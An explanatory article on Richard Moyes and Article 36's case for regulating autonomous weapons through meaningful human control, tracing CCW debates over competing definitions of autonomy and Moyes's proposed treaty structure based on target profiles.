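# Richard Moyes on why rules for autonomous weapons should start from human control, not a definition of autonomy

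## The Geneva talks and the competing definitions of an autonomous weapon

Richard Moyes directs Article 36, a British disarmament organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. AFP (2018), in *UN reopens talks on defining 'killer robots'*, also introduced him as a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against such weapons. In the loosest sense, an autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to find and strike targets without a person choosing each one. Since 2013, Moyes and Article 36 have urged governments to settle what control people must keep over the use of force before trying to define these weapons more exactly. Governments still put considerable effort into definitions, but they had agreed on none by the end of 2018.

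### The forum

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention provides a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, saw this design as an advantage because states could add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

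The parties decide by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a new protocol or a definition. Any wording therefore has to satisfy the governments that own or are developing the weapons in question. The parties can still agree quickly. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, noted that they took only two years to agree their ban on blinding lasers.

In 2013 the parties took up the subject under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, without agreeing what the name covered. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's 2016 Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. Despite its name, the group is open to all the treaty's parties, other states and non-governmental organisations. It first met in November 2017. Wareham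 (2018), in the campaign's *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at its second session, in April 2018.

### What a definition decides

In arms control, a definition usually determines what a rule covers. The US paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) gives an example from the CCW itself, where the definition of a "remotely-delivered mine" determines which mines are subject to one set of restrictions. A rule on autonomous weapons would cover equipment that armed forces already own if the definition were wide, but a narrow definition would exclude everything now in service and perhaps everything anyone plans to build. Likewise, a government can pledge never to acquire autonomous weapons without giving anything up if it defines them as machines nobody can make.

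At the informal meeting of May 2014, participants first disagreed over whether to define any terms yet. Boulanin recorded the countries' positions. The United States thought it would be "imprudent if not impossible to define the terms now", and France also called the exercise premature. China held that without a clear definition the discussion would lack focus and reach no meaningful conclusion. Japan wanted a common understanding of the subject but suspected it was too early to work on a definition. Moyes was among those who wanted to wait.

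Moyes and the United States agreed on little else. His campaign wanted a treaty. The United States argued in 2017 that the existing law of war already governed every weapon, whatever its label, and that a working definition drafted "with a view toward describing weapons that should be banned" would turn the talks into bargaining over which weapons it covered. By April 2018, as Pytlak (2018) reported in *One coin, two sides*, the United States was refusing to negotiate any new document, whether legally or politically binding.

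### Five definitions and one naval gun

The most widely borrowed definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. It covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a ...", and expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override. The directive put weapons meant to engage only targets that a person has already selected, such as many homing missiles, in a separate "semi-autonomous" class. It also exempted mines, although nobody chooses a mine's victim either, which shows how much drafters can narrow a directive's scope by listing exceptions.

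The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of armed conflict, used wording similar to the American definition. Shortly before the April 2018 session, Lawfare, a website on law and security, quoted the ICRC's wording as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC had recommended this functional approach to the Geneva meetings in 2015, arguing that few people object to a machine navigating or scouting by itself, but many object to it applying force.

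Britain defined autonomy far more narrowly. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence wrote that autonomous systems would "in effect be self-aware" and would need "the same level of situation understanding as a human". It classed systems that merely followed rules as "automated". Its short definition, which Britain still endorsed in 2018, required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction".

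Germany told the GGE in April 2018 that it did not intend to acquire weapons that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their use against individuals, according to *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak, 2018), a daily account of the talks. Germany added that a working definition was not a goal in itself, and that states needed some idea of the rules they wanted before they could write a definition.

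That same month, China submitted a list of five features that define an autonomous weapon, which Kania (2018) quoted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The weapon must be lethal. It must be autonomous, with an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". It must be impossible to stop, so that "once started there is no way to terminate the device". It must be indiscriminate, killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". And it must evolve, learning from its surroundings so that its abilities grow "in a way exceeding human expectations".

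The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, is a convenient test of these definitions. Once the crew switches it on, it can find and fire at whatever matches its settings, though a sailor can override it.

| Definition | Deciding question | Does it cover the Phalanx? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Once activated, can it select and engage targets by itself? | Yes, even with a human supervisor |
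| ICRC, in use by early 2018 | Is it autonomous in selecting and attacking targets? | Yes |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Does it understand higher-level intent? | No: it follows rules |
| Germany, April 2018 | Are humans wholly absent from decisions to use it against individuals? | Probably not: a crew activates it, and its targets are missiles |
| China, April 2018 | Does it have all five features? | No: among other things, the crew can stop it |

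The German entry is the least certain, because Germany was describing a weapon it did not want and had not offered those words as a full definition. On China, Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* made the same observation about the Phalanx and the off switch. It also pointed out that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, already forbids weapons that nobody can use discriminately. A ban on the Chinese terms would therefore have outlawed weapons that were already unlawful and that few commanders would want, because they could not turn them off. China did call for a ban on 13 April 2018, but only on use. Kania noted that the Chinese military's dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more loosely, without requiring it to be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

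A yes in the table does not mean that anyone proposed to scrap the Phalanx. The American definition only made a weapon subject to the department's internal policy. Boulanin found that systems like the Phalanx had caused limited concern because they are mostly used defensively, against objects and in simple surroundings. The ICRC favoured a broad category largely because states could decide afterwards which weapons in it needed restricting.

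Several governments had first decided which weapons a definition should leave out and were looking for wording to match. The Russian Federation was the most candid about this. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018), it objected to a definition by critical functions because "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems", which in its view performed some tasks better than people and complied with the law. Greece wanted to exclude defensive weapons, such as those that intercept missiles.

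### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Most attempts to keep existing weapons out of the definition relied on the view that an automatic or automated machine carries out a script, while an autonomous one does something more. It was difficult to specify what else an autonomous machine does.

According to Boulanin, France distinguished automated from autonomous systems by their predictability. An automated system works in a structured environment where its operator can foresee what it will do. An autonomous system can work in an open and changing environment, and may run on algorithms whose response to a given situation the operator cannot always foresee. Britain set a much higher threshold for autonomy, requiring human-like understanding. Sweden doubted that there was a line between automation and autonomy, and described them as a continuum. Roboticists use "autonomous" in a less demanding sense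 than any of these governments. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and a campaigner against these weapons, told Army Technology that in his field the word just means a robot with sensors under the sole control of a computer program, a definition the Phalanx easily meets.

The French test has some merit, because unpredictability is a large part of what worries people about these weapons. But predictability depends on a weapon's surroundings as well as the weapon itself. A gun that is predictable on open water may be much less predictable near civilian air traffic, even with the same software, and it would be odd to say that moving it had made it autonomous. Germany tried to avoid the problem by commissioning a model that scored autonomy on several scales, including sensors, human control and tolerance of errors. Such scores may help an engineer compare two systems, but diplomats cannot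 use them alone to decide how much autonomy is too much.

The United States rejected this line of inquiry. It argued that the type of algorithm a weapon runs should matter no more in law than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, and that the legal question is how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. For some governments, though, the distinction was useful because it kept existing weapons out of the discussion. The European Union told the GGE, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that automated and remotely operated systems were not LAWS and that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist.

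### The April 2018 session

The GGE spent the first two days of its April 2018 session on "characterisation", its word for describing the systems under discussion without committing anyone to a legal definition. The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, offered four ways to do this, which he set out in the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018).

Under the separative approach, states would set aside characteristics irrelevant to the CCW's purposes and collect the relevant ones. France liked the first step, since saying what LAWS are not would clear up misunderstandings at once. Under the cumulative approach, states would list every proposed characteristic, from physical performance to reliability, and test each against technical, legal or political criteria. Germany leaned toward this approach, while Austria thought such definitions unhelpful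 and wanted to determine how much human control was necessary. Under the accountability approach, states would look at the functions and decisions that people hand over to machines in a given context and ask who is accountable for them. Under the purpose-oriented approach, they would start from the consequences they wanted or feared and work back to the weapons. Gill's example was Mexico's preference for starting from the law.

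Even the list of approaches caused some confusion. Gill's summary says the accountability approach avoids levels of autonomy, but Pytlak, who followed the debate for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, understood it to use such levels as benchmarks. She observed that states kept combining separate questions (whether to have a definition, how to reach one, what to put in it) and so talked past one another.

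The chair's list of proposed attributes ranged from being under no human control after activation to being able to switch itself into an autonomous mode. Delegations also debated whether close-in weapons such as the Phalanx fell within their mandate, and heard a case study of a land-based defence against rockets and mortars that combines automation with human oversight. They did make progress in recognising that purely technical criteria would not be enough, because a machine that is only semi-autonomous overall can have highly autonomous critical functions, while a highly autonomous machine can have none.

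Delegations at the session felt they could postpone deciding whether LAWS had to be lethal, whether a stop button mattered, whether self-learning was essential and whether such weapons already existed. The British and Chinese definitions differed from the American and Red Cross ones on most of these questions, and the answers determine whether a Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon. Gill concluded that the human element in the use of force, however states worded it, "has emerged as a central consideration". The group met again in August and ended the year without a definition, but with a set of possible guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons.

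### The House of Lords and the British definition

Three days after the April session closed, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published a report on AI in Britain that dealt partly with weapons. It judged the Ministry of Defence's definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments. According to Army Technology, the United States, Norway and France all based their definitions on the degree of human involvement, not on whether a machine could grasp intentions. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree new wording within eight months, so that Britain's definition would be "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world".

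The peers complained that the definition limited what Britain could contribute in Geneva and, in words that Article 36 quoted in *Lords AI committee*, "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition". They were also concerned that Britain's own forces might drift into using increasingly autonomous weapons while the government kept saying, truthfully by its own definition, that it had none and planned none.

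In a reply that the website Parallel Parliament carries under *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the government pointed out that the GGE was "yet to achieve consensus on an internationally accepted definition", so there was no international standard to align with. This was correct but did not answer the criticism, because few other governments required a weapon to understand its commander's intent, even though they disagreed about much else.

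The ministry shifted its position slightly in a 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming. It kept its official definition but accepted that people use "autonomy" differently in different settings. Even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous in a technical setting, while no foreseeable machine would in an ethical or legal one. The ministry found the term more useful for describing a system's relative ability to accomplish a task. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 welcomed the note, but its advice differed from the Lords'. It thought Britain would be wise not to rush into a new definition, and would do better to spell out what human control it meant to keep over choosing targets and applying force to them.

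## Moyes's case against settling a definition of autonomy first

Article 36 had been giving governments much the same advice since November 2013, when it sent delegates to a CCW meeting an unsigned memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), which described an autonomous weapon only loosely, as sensors, targeting software and a weapon working together, perhaps from different places. Article 36 noted that the terminology was unsettled and left it so. The question it wanted delegates to answer was: "In the operation of AWS, what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems.)

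### From the machine to the attack

Article 36 thought no state was likely to defend a machine that roamed freely, killing people without reporting back to anyone. It also thought that having a person in the system would not help much if that person only pressed a "fire button" every time a light came on, with no other information. Delegates had to work out what lay between these two extremes.

The memorandum illustrated the problem using the example of a weapon already in service. A commander launches a sensor-fused munition, such as the SMArt 155, over a chosen area. Its sensors search for anything that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. Whether this munition is autonomous depends on the definition. The British wording excludes it because it follows rules, while the Red Cross wording arguably covers it. Asking about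 human control is more useful because it leads to questions about how large the area is, how long the search lasts and what else there might match the description. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match it.

It asked governments to explain in detail how they controlled the weapons they already had, and warned against letting "hypothetical scenarios" lead the discussion. Governments can answer that request without agreeing on what "autonomous" means.

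Moyes developed the argument under his own name in 2016, first in March at a Red Cross expert meeting, whose proceedings appeared as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), and then in April in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, an Article 36 background paper for the CCW. He began from two premises that restate the memorandum's extremes. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising substantive control. Together they imply that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial, a threshold Moyes calls "meaningful".

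The premise about wholly uncontrolled machines is an opinion, and its acceptance does not prove it right. That may be enough for a negotiation, since diplomats need a starting point that nobody disputes. In a statement to the 2015 meeting, published in Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), Laura Boillot said that no delegation had argued for weapons without human control. But agreement about the extremes leaves many questions open. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Moyes and Heather Roff, a research fellow at Oxford, asked, among other things, whether control applies to the technology or to the wider situation in which people use it, how much of it a programmer can build in beforehand, and whether current military practice should set the standard. They expected many of the answers to be political.

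### Why start with human control

Moyes's main reason was that the worry about autonomous weapons is about people losing their part in using force. In the April 2016 paper, he argued that people have to describe that human part before they can judge whether a particular technology threatens it. This was especially important because the technologies were diverse and often hypothetical. He also thought governments with different expectations of what autonomous weapons would do for them could more easily join a discussion that began with control.

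Moyes also had a legal reason for not starting with a definition of autonomy. IHL requires people to make judgements about each attack, and its rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Moyes took this to mean humans. On his account, a machine programmed to fire at the heat pattern of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process, not applying the law. A commander has to anticipate the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful. On this view, a machine cannot lawfully proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, however sophisticated it becomes.

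This argument needs no definition of autonomy, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "attack". Moyes accepted that one attack can involve several strikes on several targets. He feared that armed forces with more autonomous weapons would stretch the term to cover larger areas and longer periods, until the human judgement behind an attack was too general to protect anyone. Existing law did not specify a limit, so he wanted states to recognise a requirement for meaningful control. The meaning of "attack" is also disputed, although lawyers had been working with the term for decades.

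Lieutenant Colonel John Stroud-Turp of the British Ministry of Defence took the opposite view at the same Red Cross meeting. According to the summary of his talk in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he thought that without "some hard definitions" the debate would "continue to drift between polarized views". In a statement published by the EEAS in April 2018, the European Union made the milder claim that a preliminary working definition would help the talks make progress.

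Stroud-Turp had a point, since delegates did keep talking past one another. But the definition he offered as a reference point was Britain's own, and he considered it extremely unlikely that anyone could build a machine that met it. He also described British practice without using the definition, and his description, that a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons, briefly answered the question Article 36 had asked in 2013.

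Thomas Nash of Article 36 addressed the same complaint a month later in *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016). Some delegates had said the day before that LAWS were hard to define, while many had affirmed that weapons should always be under human control. Nash suggested that the delegates who had affirmed human control should work on what it required.

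### The 2016 working definition

Moyes did propose a working definition at the end of his April 2016 paper. States would understand LAWS as weapons that have "elements of autonomy" but lack "the necessary forms of human control". The phrase "elements of autonomy" can stay imprecise because it only marks out a broad category. A weapon is unacceptable because it lacks the necessary control, whether through its design or the way people use it, and not merely because it belongs to that category.

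The same weapon can therefore fall on either side of the line. Moyes gave the example of a system that strikes individual fighting vehicles in a group. Its use might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less about their surroundings, and at some point can no longer make a reasonable legal assessment. Delegates who adopted this definition would have had to decide where that point lies, and so would have spent their time specifying control, as Moyes intended.

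Critics objected that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes replied that they had missed the point, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are equally vague until somebody specifies the control they refer to. He preferred "meaningful" because it was general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggested human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. He also suspected that some diplomats were uneasy about a phrase that states had not coined. Boillot had already invited governments to press for focused work on the idea if they found it too vague.

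This is a good reply to anyone who wants a different adjective, but a weaker one to Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, who objected in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". At the Red Cross meeting she had discussed the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches a set area for hostile radar signals and attacks them. Nobody can intervene after activation, but Ekelhof thought humans could still be in control because they had already set the goals, developed the targets and chosen the weapon. Moyes later placed a similar weapon, the Harop, at the edge of what he would accept. People who agree that control matters can still disagree about a particular weapon.

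As Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote, human control helps to "sidestep recalcitrant definitional problems" about autonomy and automation but leaves many substantive issues to settle. Governments that bargained over the meaning of "autonomous" to protect their own weapons can do the same with "necessary control". But they would at least be arguing about what a commander must know and be able to do, which is much closer to what worries people.

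### The circularity problem

Moyes's definition used LAWS to name only the unacceptable weapons. Article 36 acknowledged in an unsigned paper on weapon reviews, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), that the term could equally name a broad category in which only some weapons were unacceptable. It said there was "no 'right answer'" because the CCW had invented the term for its own work. The line around the unacceptable weapons might fall in the same place either way, but the choice was still political, because the broad usage made it easier to raise questions about existing weapons, while the narrow one gave campaigners a name for exactly what they wanted to prohibit. Moyes described the same two options at a side event in April 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018).

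Two days later Noel Sharkey pointed out a problem with the narrow usage when he spoke to the GGE for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic group. In what he called a pedantic note in ICRAC's statement (2018), he said that "we cannot talk about the meaningful human control of LAWS", because a weapon under such control would no longer be autonomous. Sharkey agreed with Moyes on the main question. The day before, in another ICRAC statement (2018), he had warned delegates against chasing definitions of LAWS "down the rabbit hole of AI".

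His remark was more damaging than he made it sound. If LAWS are uncontrolled by definition, requiring them to be under control is contradictory, and banning them adds little until somebody specifies what control is required. In his 2016 statement, for example, Nash argued that accepting the need for human control "necessarily leads to a prohibition" of LAWS, because Article 36 understood them as systems without the control they would need to be permissible. The reasoning is valid, but the resulting ban would cover only impermissible weapons. A government could agree to it, announce that its own weapons had the necessary control, and change nothing.

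The definition is still useful for organising talks despite this objection, because its purpose was to make delegates specify control. Article 36 openly called "meaningful human control" a placeholder in its 2017 paper. The phrase would have made a poor treaty text without much more detail.

### The 2019 diagnosis

By 2019 Moyes had changed his approach. In a March statement to the GGE, published by Article 36 (2019), he said that control, characterisation and the law were interlinked. He described autonomous weapons by what they do. They compare sensor data with a stored description of a target, and can apply force to the source of the data. In August he explained in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) why the search for a definition had gone badly.

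Moyes wrote that LAWS was a central term in the debate but "undefined and in many ways unhelpful". He saw a familiar "classification problem", in which political anxieties shape the categories as much as analysis does. Some states feared that a wide category would include weapons they already owned. Others found it hard to think about futuristic systems without examining present ones, and worried that a narrow category would shield existing technology from criticism. In his notes, Moyes cited France and Germany, which wanted to discuss only fully autonomous weapons that did not yet exist. But Switzerland had argued that a simple and "unintelligent" weapon could still be highly autonomous in its critical functions.

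His more original criticism was that states trying to separate "autonomous" from "automatic" weapons were dividing a category they had not first described. He pointed out that both labels apply to weapons that work in the same basic way. A machine analyses sensor data and applies force at a particular time and place, without a human assessing the data. Moyes called this the sensor-analysis-force process and proposed it as the outer boundary of the category. This boundary includes landmines, certain guided missiles and missile defences, but excludes an ordinary artillery shell, because a person chooses where and when it strikes.

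Moyes thought the states that wanted a narrower discussion made some important arguments about predictability. He also took account of Germany's concern about machines that pursue no pre-defined goals. In his terms, such a machine would probably write its own target profile, the set of conditions under which it applies force. Germany wanted to use this feature to set the limits of the discussion, but Moyes suggested making it the subject of a rule.

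In a policy note for Article 36 (2019) that November, Moyes argued that even governments that wanted to ban only the most extreme weapons needed to describe a wider category. Weapons that states did not prohibit would still need some constraints, he said, so a legal instrument had to cover them too. He conceded that a formal definition of the broad category "would need to set this boundary carefully". In *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), its online introduction to the note, Article 36 said that the structure did not require states to settle "what is autonomy?" or "what is human control?"

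The claim about autonomy is largely justified. The outer boundary is no longer circular, because it depends on whether a weapon fires on sensor data that no human has assessed, and one can establish that before deciding whether the weapon is "autonomous" or adequately controlled. Some cases remain awkward, such as missiles that home in on a signal an operator has selected. Moyes set these aside because a person has assessed the sensor data, even though nobody has fixed the exact point of impact.

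The claim about human control goes too far. Some of the prohibitions he proposed depend on observable features, such as whether a weapon identifies people as targets. But he also wanted to prohibit systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, and to limit the area and duration of other systems' use so that commanders could make proper legal judgements. States would still have to decide how much control is enough, but unlike with the 2016 definition, they could first agree on which weapons they were discussing.

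### A definition he accepts

Moyes had to defend this position before a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons systems on 8 June 2023. UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Lord Grocott put it to the witnesses that an international agreement requires a definition, because "you need to know what you are talking about". Sharkey offered the American wording and mentioned the Red Cross version. Asked whether he agreed, Moyes replied, "Yes, broadly." He said that Article 36's approach followed the same basic concepts as the Red Cross definition, and that autonomous weapons were systems that use sensors to determine specifically where and when to apply force.

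Moyes added that he did not want to prohibit everything this definition covered. It included missile defences, which he considered effectively controlled. Grocott was "still not clear" and asked for an existing weapon that Moyes would ban. Moyes was not sure that any current system was straightforwardly beyond meaningful control. He would prohibit a system that kept learning its target profiles after activation, or one whose users could not limit where and for how long it operated. He would also ban sentry guns on the Korean border if they operated in a mode that targeted people autonomously, which they could do but did not.

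Grocott's difficulty was understandable, because a legislator can use a broad definition to decide which weapons to examine, but not which ones to forbid. Moyes's clearest examples were also of things armed forces were not yet doing. He had chosen to separate the question of what to examine from the question of what to forbid. When Lord Triesman asked how rules could keep up with technology, Moyes told the committee that the rules should specify what users must understand and be able to constrain, without being "tied to specific technological configurations".

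## The rules Moyes proposed instead

The rules Moyes described to the Lords in 2023 came from papers he wrote between 2016 and 2019. They start from what the law of war requires of someone who orders an attack.

### What counts as one attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of IHL's targeting rules, allows armed forces to attack only specific military objectives. Destroying the objective must offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Whoever plans the attack must check what the target is, weigh the expected harm to civilians against that advantage, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Moyes reserved these judgements for people in his April 2016 paper for Article 36.

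Moyes feared that armed forces would extend a single attack over larger areas and longer periods, and he linked this to how they plan, on several levels from a single engagement to a whole campaign. He pointed out that a commander who judged only the campaign might find it lawful based on its broad expected results, even though it contained many strikes that would each be unlawful.

Moyes thought that stretching the meaning of "an attack" also weakened the case for relying on national weapon reviews, which Britain preferred to new rules. Reviewers test a weapon against existing law, but the test means little if using the weapon gradually changes what they count as one attack.

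Lawyers still disagree about where an attack with such a weapon begins and ends. The ICRC argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. This would largely prevent the stretching of "attack" that Moyes feared, since a commander could not normally judge fifty unrelated strikes as one. But a single decision to activate the weapon could still cover all fifty. The user would have to foresee every possible strike over the whole area and period, which the ICRC thinks is possible only under strict limits.

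*Autonomous control is human control*, an article on the ICRC's blog, took the more permissive view that attackers may sometimes meet their legal obligations by relying on an autonomous weapon. Some reliance on machines is unavoidable, since anyone who drops a guided bomb relies on its guidance system. Moyes objected to relying on a machine to recognise civilians, and in 2019 he suggested a rule against assuming that a machine would do so.

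### Four elements of control

Moyes divided human control into four elements, which also appear in his paper with Heather Roff. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it responds as expected, seldom fails, and works in a way its users can understand. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and where they will use it. They must make a timely judgement and act on it, with some possibility of intervening afterwards. The commander must be accountable, and so must the people who build the weapon, maintain it and supply the information. Roff and Moyes wanted mechanisms for control before, during and after a weapon's use.

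These elements work together, so a very reliable weapon is still poorly controlled if the commander does not know who is in the area. Moyes thought predictability depended mainly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings. A large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. But in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer search always mean less control.

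He was less definite about intervention. In the Red Cross proceedings, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he wrote that a clear capacity to intervene "will be necessary" for a system that may operate for longer. The April paper uses the weaker phrases "some capacity" and "may be necessary". The difference matters for weapons like the Harpy, which nobody can stop once it is searching.

### "Where and when" or "what"

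The four elements describe what people need, but they do not identify the weapons that make control difficult. Moyes identified them in his August 2019 paper for Article 36, using a distinction Roff had drawn at a CCW meeting three years earlier. A person using a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb applies force to a "where and when", directing it at the place where they believe the target is. The intelligence may be wrong or the shell may fall short, but the weapon needs no description of the target.

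Weapons that use the sensor-analysis-force process apply force to a "what" rather than at a specific place and time. A person activates them within some limits of space and time but does not know exactly where or when they will apply force.

The target profile of such a weapon determines what it strikes. Many landmines use weight, some torpedoes use sound, and some missile defences use a radar signature. Moyes's simplest example was an anti-personnel mine that explodes when something heavier than 10 kg presses on it. Its designers meant it for enemy soldiers, but the mine responds to any person, animal or vehicle that is heavy enough. An anti-vehicle mine might require more than 150 kg. Fewer things press that hard, so its profile is narrower, but it still does not match the designers' intention exactly. Moyes cited research done at Loughborough University for the charity Landmine Action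 in 2001. It found that a skipping child can easily exert more than 150 kg of force.

Governments had therefore argued about target profiles long before they argued about autonomy. In negotiations on mines, they debated sensitive fuses and anti-handling devices, either of which can make an anti-vehicle mine behave much like an anti-personnel one.

### A weapon that looks for hot engines

A 2013 memorandum from Article 36 describes a sensor-fused munition that might mistake a school bus for a combat vehicle. The example shows how much commanders' knowledge depends on how they use a weapon. Suppose the area it searches contains nine enemy armoured vehicles and one school bus, all ten match the profile, and the weapon is equally likely to find any of them first. The chance of hitting the bus is one in ten. Moyes gave no numbers, so these are illustrative.

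If the commander widens the area to include ten more civilian vehicles, the chance of hitting something civilian rises to 11 in 20. The commander is also less likely to know that figure. Someone may be able to count the vehicles around a single crossroads before launch, but the commander would have to guess the number across a whole district.

A count also goes out of date. The munition searches only briefly, from launch until it detonates or neutralises itself, so recent information should still hold. A weapon that searched for six hours might still be active when the schools closed and the count was no longer accurate.

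A narrower profile, requiring a tank's shape as well as its heat, might exclude the bus. It might also miss tanks that look unusual, so armed forces may prefer a cruder one. Either way, the commander has to know what else matches the profile. Moyes warned against testing a heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it targets only armoured vehicles. Machine learning makes it harder to know what else will match, because a learned profile may respond to things that do not look like the target to a person.

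The risk also rises with the number of strikes. If the weapon can hit five different vehicles in the original area, the bus has an even chance of being one of them. A larger warhead adds to the danger, because the commander cannot check what is near a target without knowing where the target is.

Moyes was sceptical of trying to solve the problem by programming the weapon to hold fire when it detects an ambulance. IHL presumes that people and objects are civilian in cases of doubt, whereas this weapon would spare only those its sensors identified as protected. Commanders might also feel free to use it in more places. He was less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its path, provided the crew still supervises it just as closely.

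### The structure of November 2019

In his November 2019 policy note for Article 36, Moyes outlined a treaty based on these ideas. It would cover every system that applies force through the sensor-analysis-force process, and would prohibit those that use sensors to identify people as targets.

His objection was partly moral. In his March 2019 statement, published by Article 36, he had admitted to "a feeling of uneasiness" about reducing a human being to a pattern of sensor data. He thought this applied to soldiers as well as civilians. Maya Brehm developed the case in a separate note for Article 36, where she doubted that sensors could capture whether someone was taking part in the fighting or was out of action. She also thought that if people were cleared from an area before such a weapon was used, anyone still there might have to show that they were not a target. But she did not think a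 ban on targeting people would be enough, since many of her objections also applied to weapons aimed at objects.

Moyes would also prohibit systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully. One example is a system whose profile comes from machine learning, so that commanders do not know what will trigger it. Another is a system whose profile changes during use without a commander's approval.

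Germany had wanted to limit the whole discussion to machines that set their own goals. A ban on profiles that change or develop in use would also cover those machines, so Germany's proposed definition would become one prohibition within a larger treaty. Germany would get the ban it wanted but would also have to accept rules for much simpler weapons.

Users of all the remaining systems would have to understand what could trigger the weapon, including things they did not intend to hit, and what its warhead would do. They would also have to limit the area, duration and number of strikes in each attack, and make their legal judgement close enough to the time of the attack for it to remain relevant. Moyes put many of these points as questions, and asked governments that considered existing law sufficient to explain how that law resolved them.

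*Key resource* (Minor and Moyes, 2020) introduced a leaflet that applied the structure to particular weapons. The table follows the version in Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021) and adds the artillery shell from Moyes's August paper.

| Treatment | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Targets people | Super aEgis II sentry gun in automatic mode |
| Prohibited | Users cannot meaningfully control it | "Black box" system with a machine-learned or changing profile |
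| Regulated | Uses sensors to find its targets, but users can control it | Phalanx; Brimstone anti-tank missile released into a set area |
| Outside the treaty | A person sets where and when force lands | Ordinary artillery shell |

Article 36 later became more cautious about machine learning. Its unsigned 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons*, left open whether a profile of an enemy tank produced by machine learning would be acceptable. The answer would depend on how the particular technique worked and affected the weapon's operation.

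### Breadth and the missing thresholds

The obvious worry for governments is that such a broad category includes weapons they already rely on. The ICRC also counts mines, sensor-fused munitions and close-in guns as autonomous weapons. Moyes replied that states would regulate most of these weapons rather than ban them. Article 36 expanded on this in 2024, using the missile defences Iron Dome and Aegis as examples. Users of these systems can understand what will trigger them and control where and for how long they operate, and the systems target weapons rather than people. Article 36 therefore thought governments could stop worrying about a ban on them.

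That is convincing for missile defences but less so for mines. An anti-personnel mine would presumably fall under the ban on targeting people, though the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty already prohibits such mines for the states that joined. An anti-vehicle mine does not target people, but it may stay armed for a long time while its surroundings change. Article 36 also wanted to prohibit any system that users could not operate in line with their duties. A strict enough limit on duration would therefore ban some mines in effect, and governments could not tell in advance which weapons would be prohibited.

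Moyes acknowledged that the broad category is also a definition. In August 2019 he called it "neutral" because it describes how a system works without judging it. He excluded shells that explode when a sensor triggers them, because the shell's path makes the sensor reading inevitable.

A definition based on function also has a practical drawback. Article 36 explained in 2024 that the same armed drone can be part of an autonomous weapons system when a separate computer directs its fire, and not when a person does. The definition emphasizes human decisions, but an inspector could not always tell from the drone alone whether its owner was following the rules.

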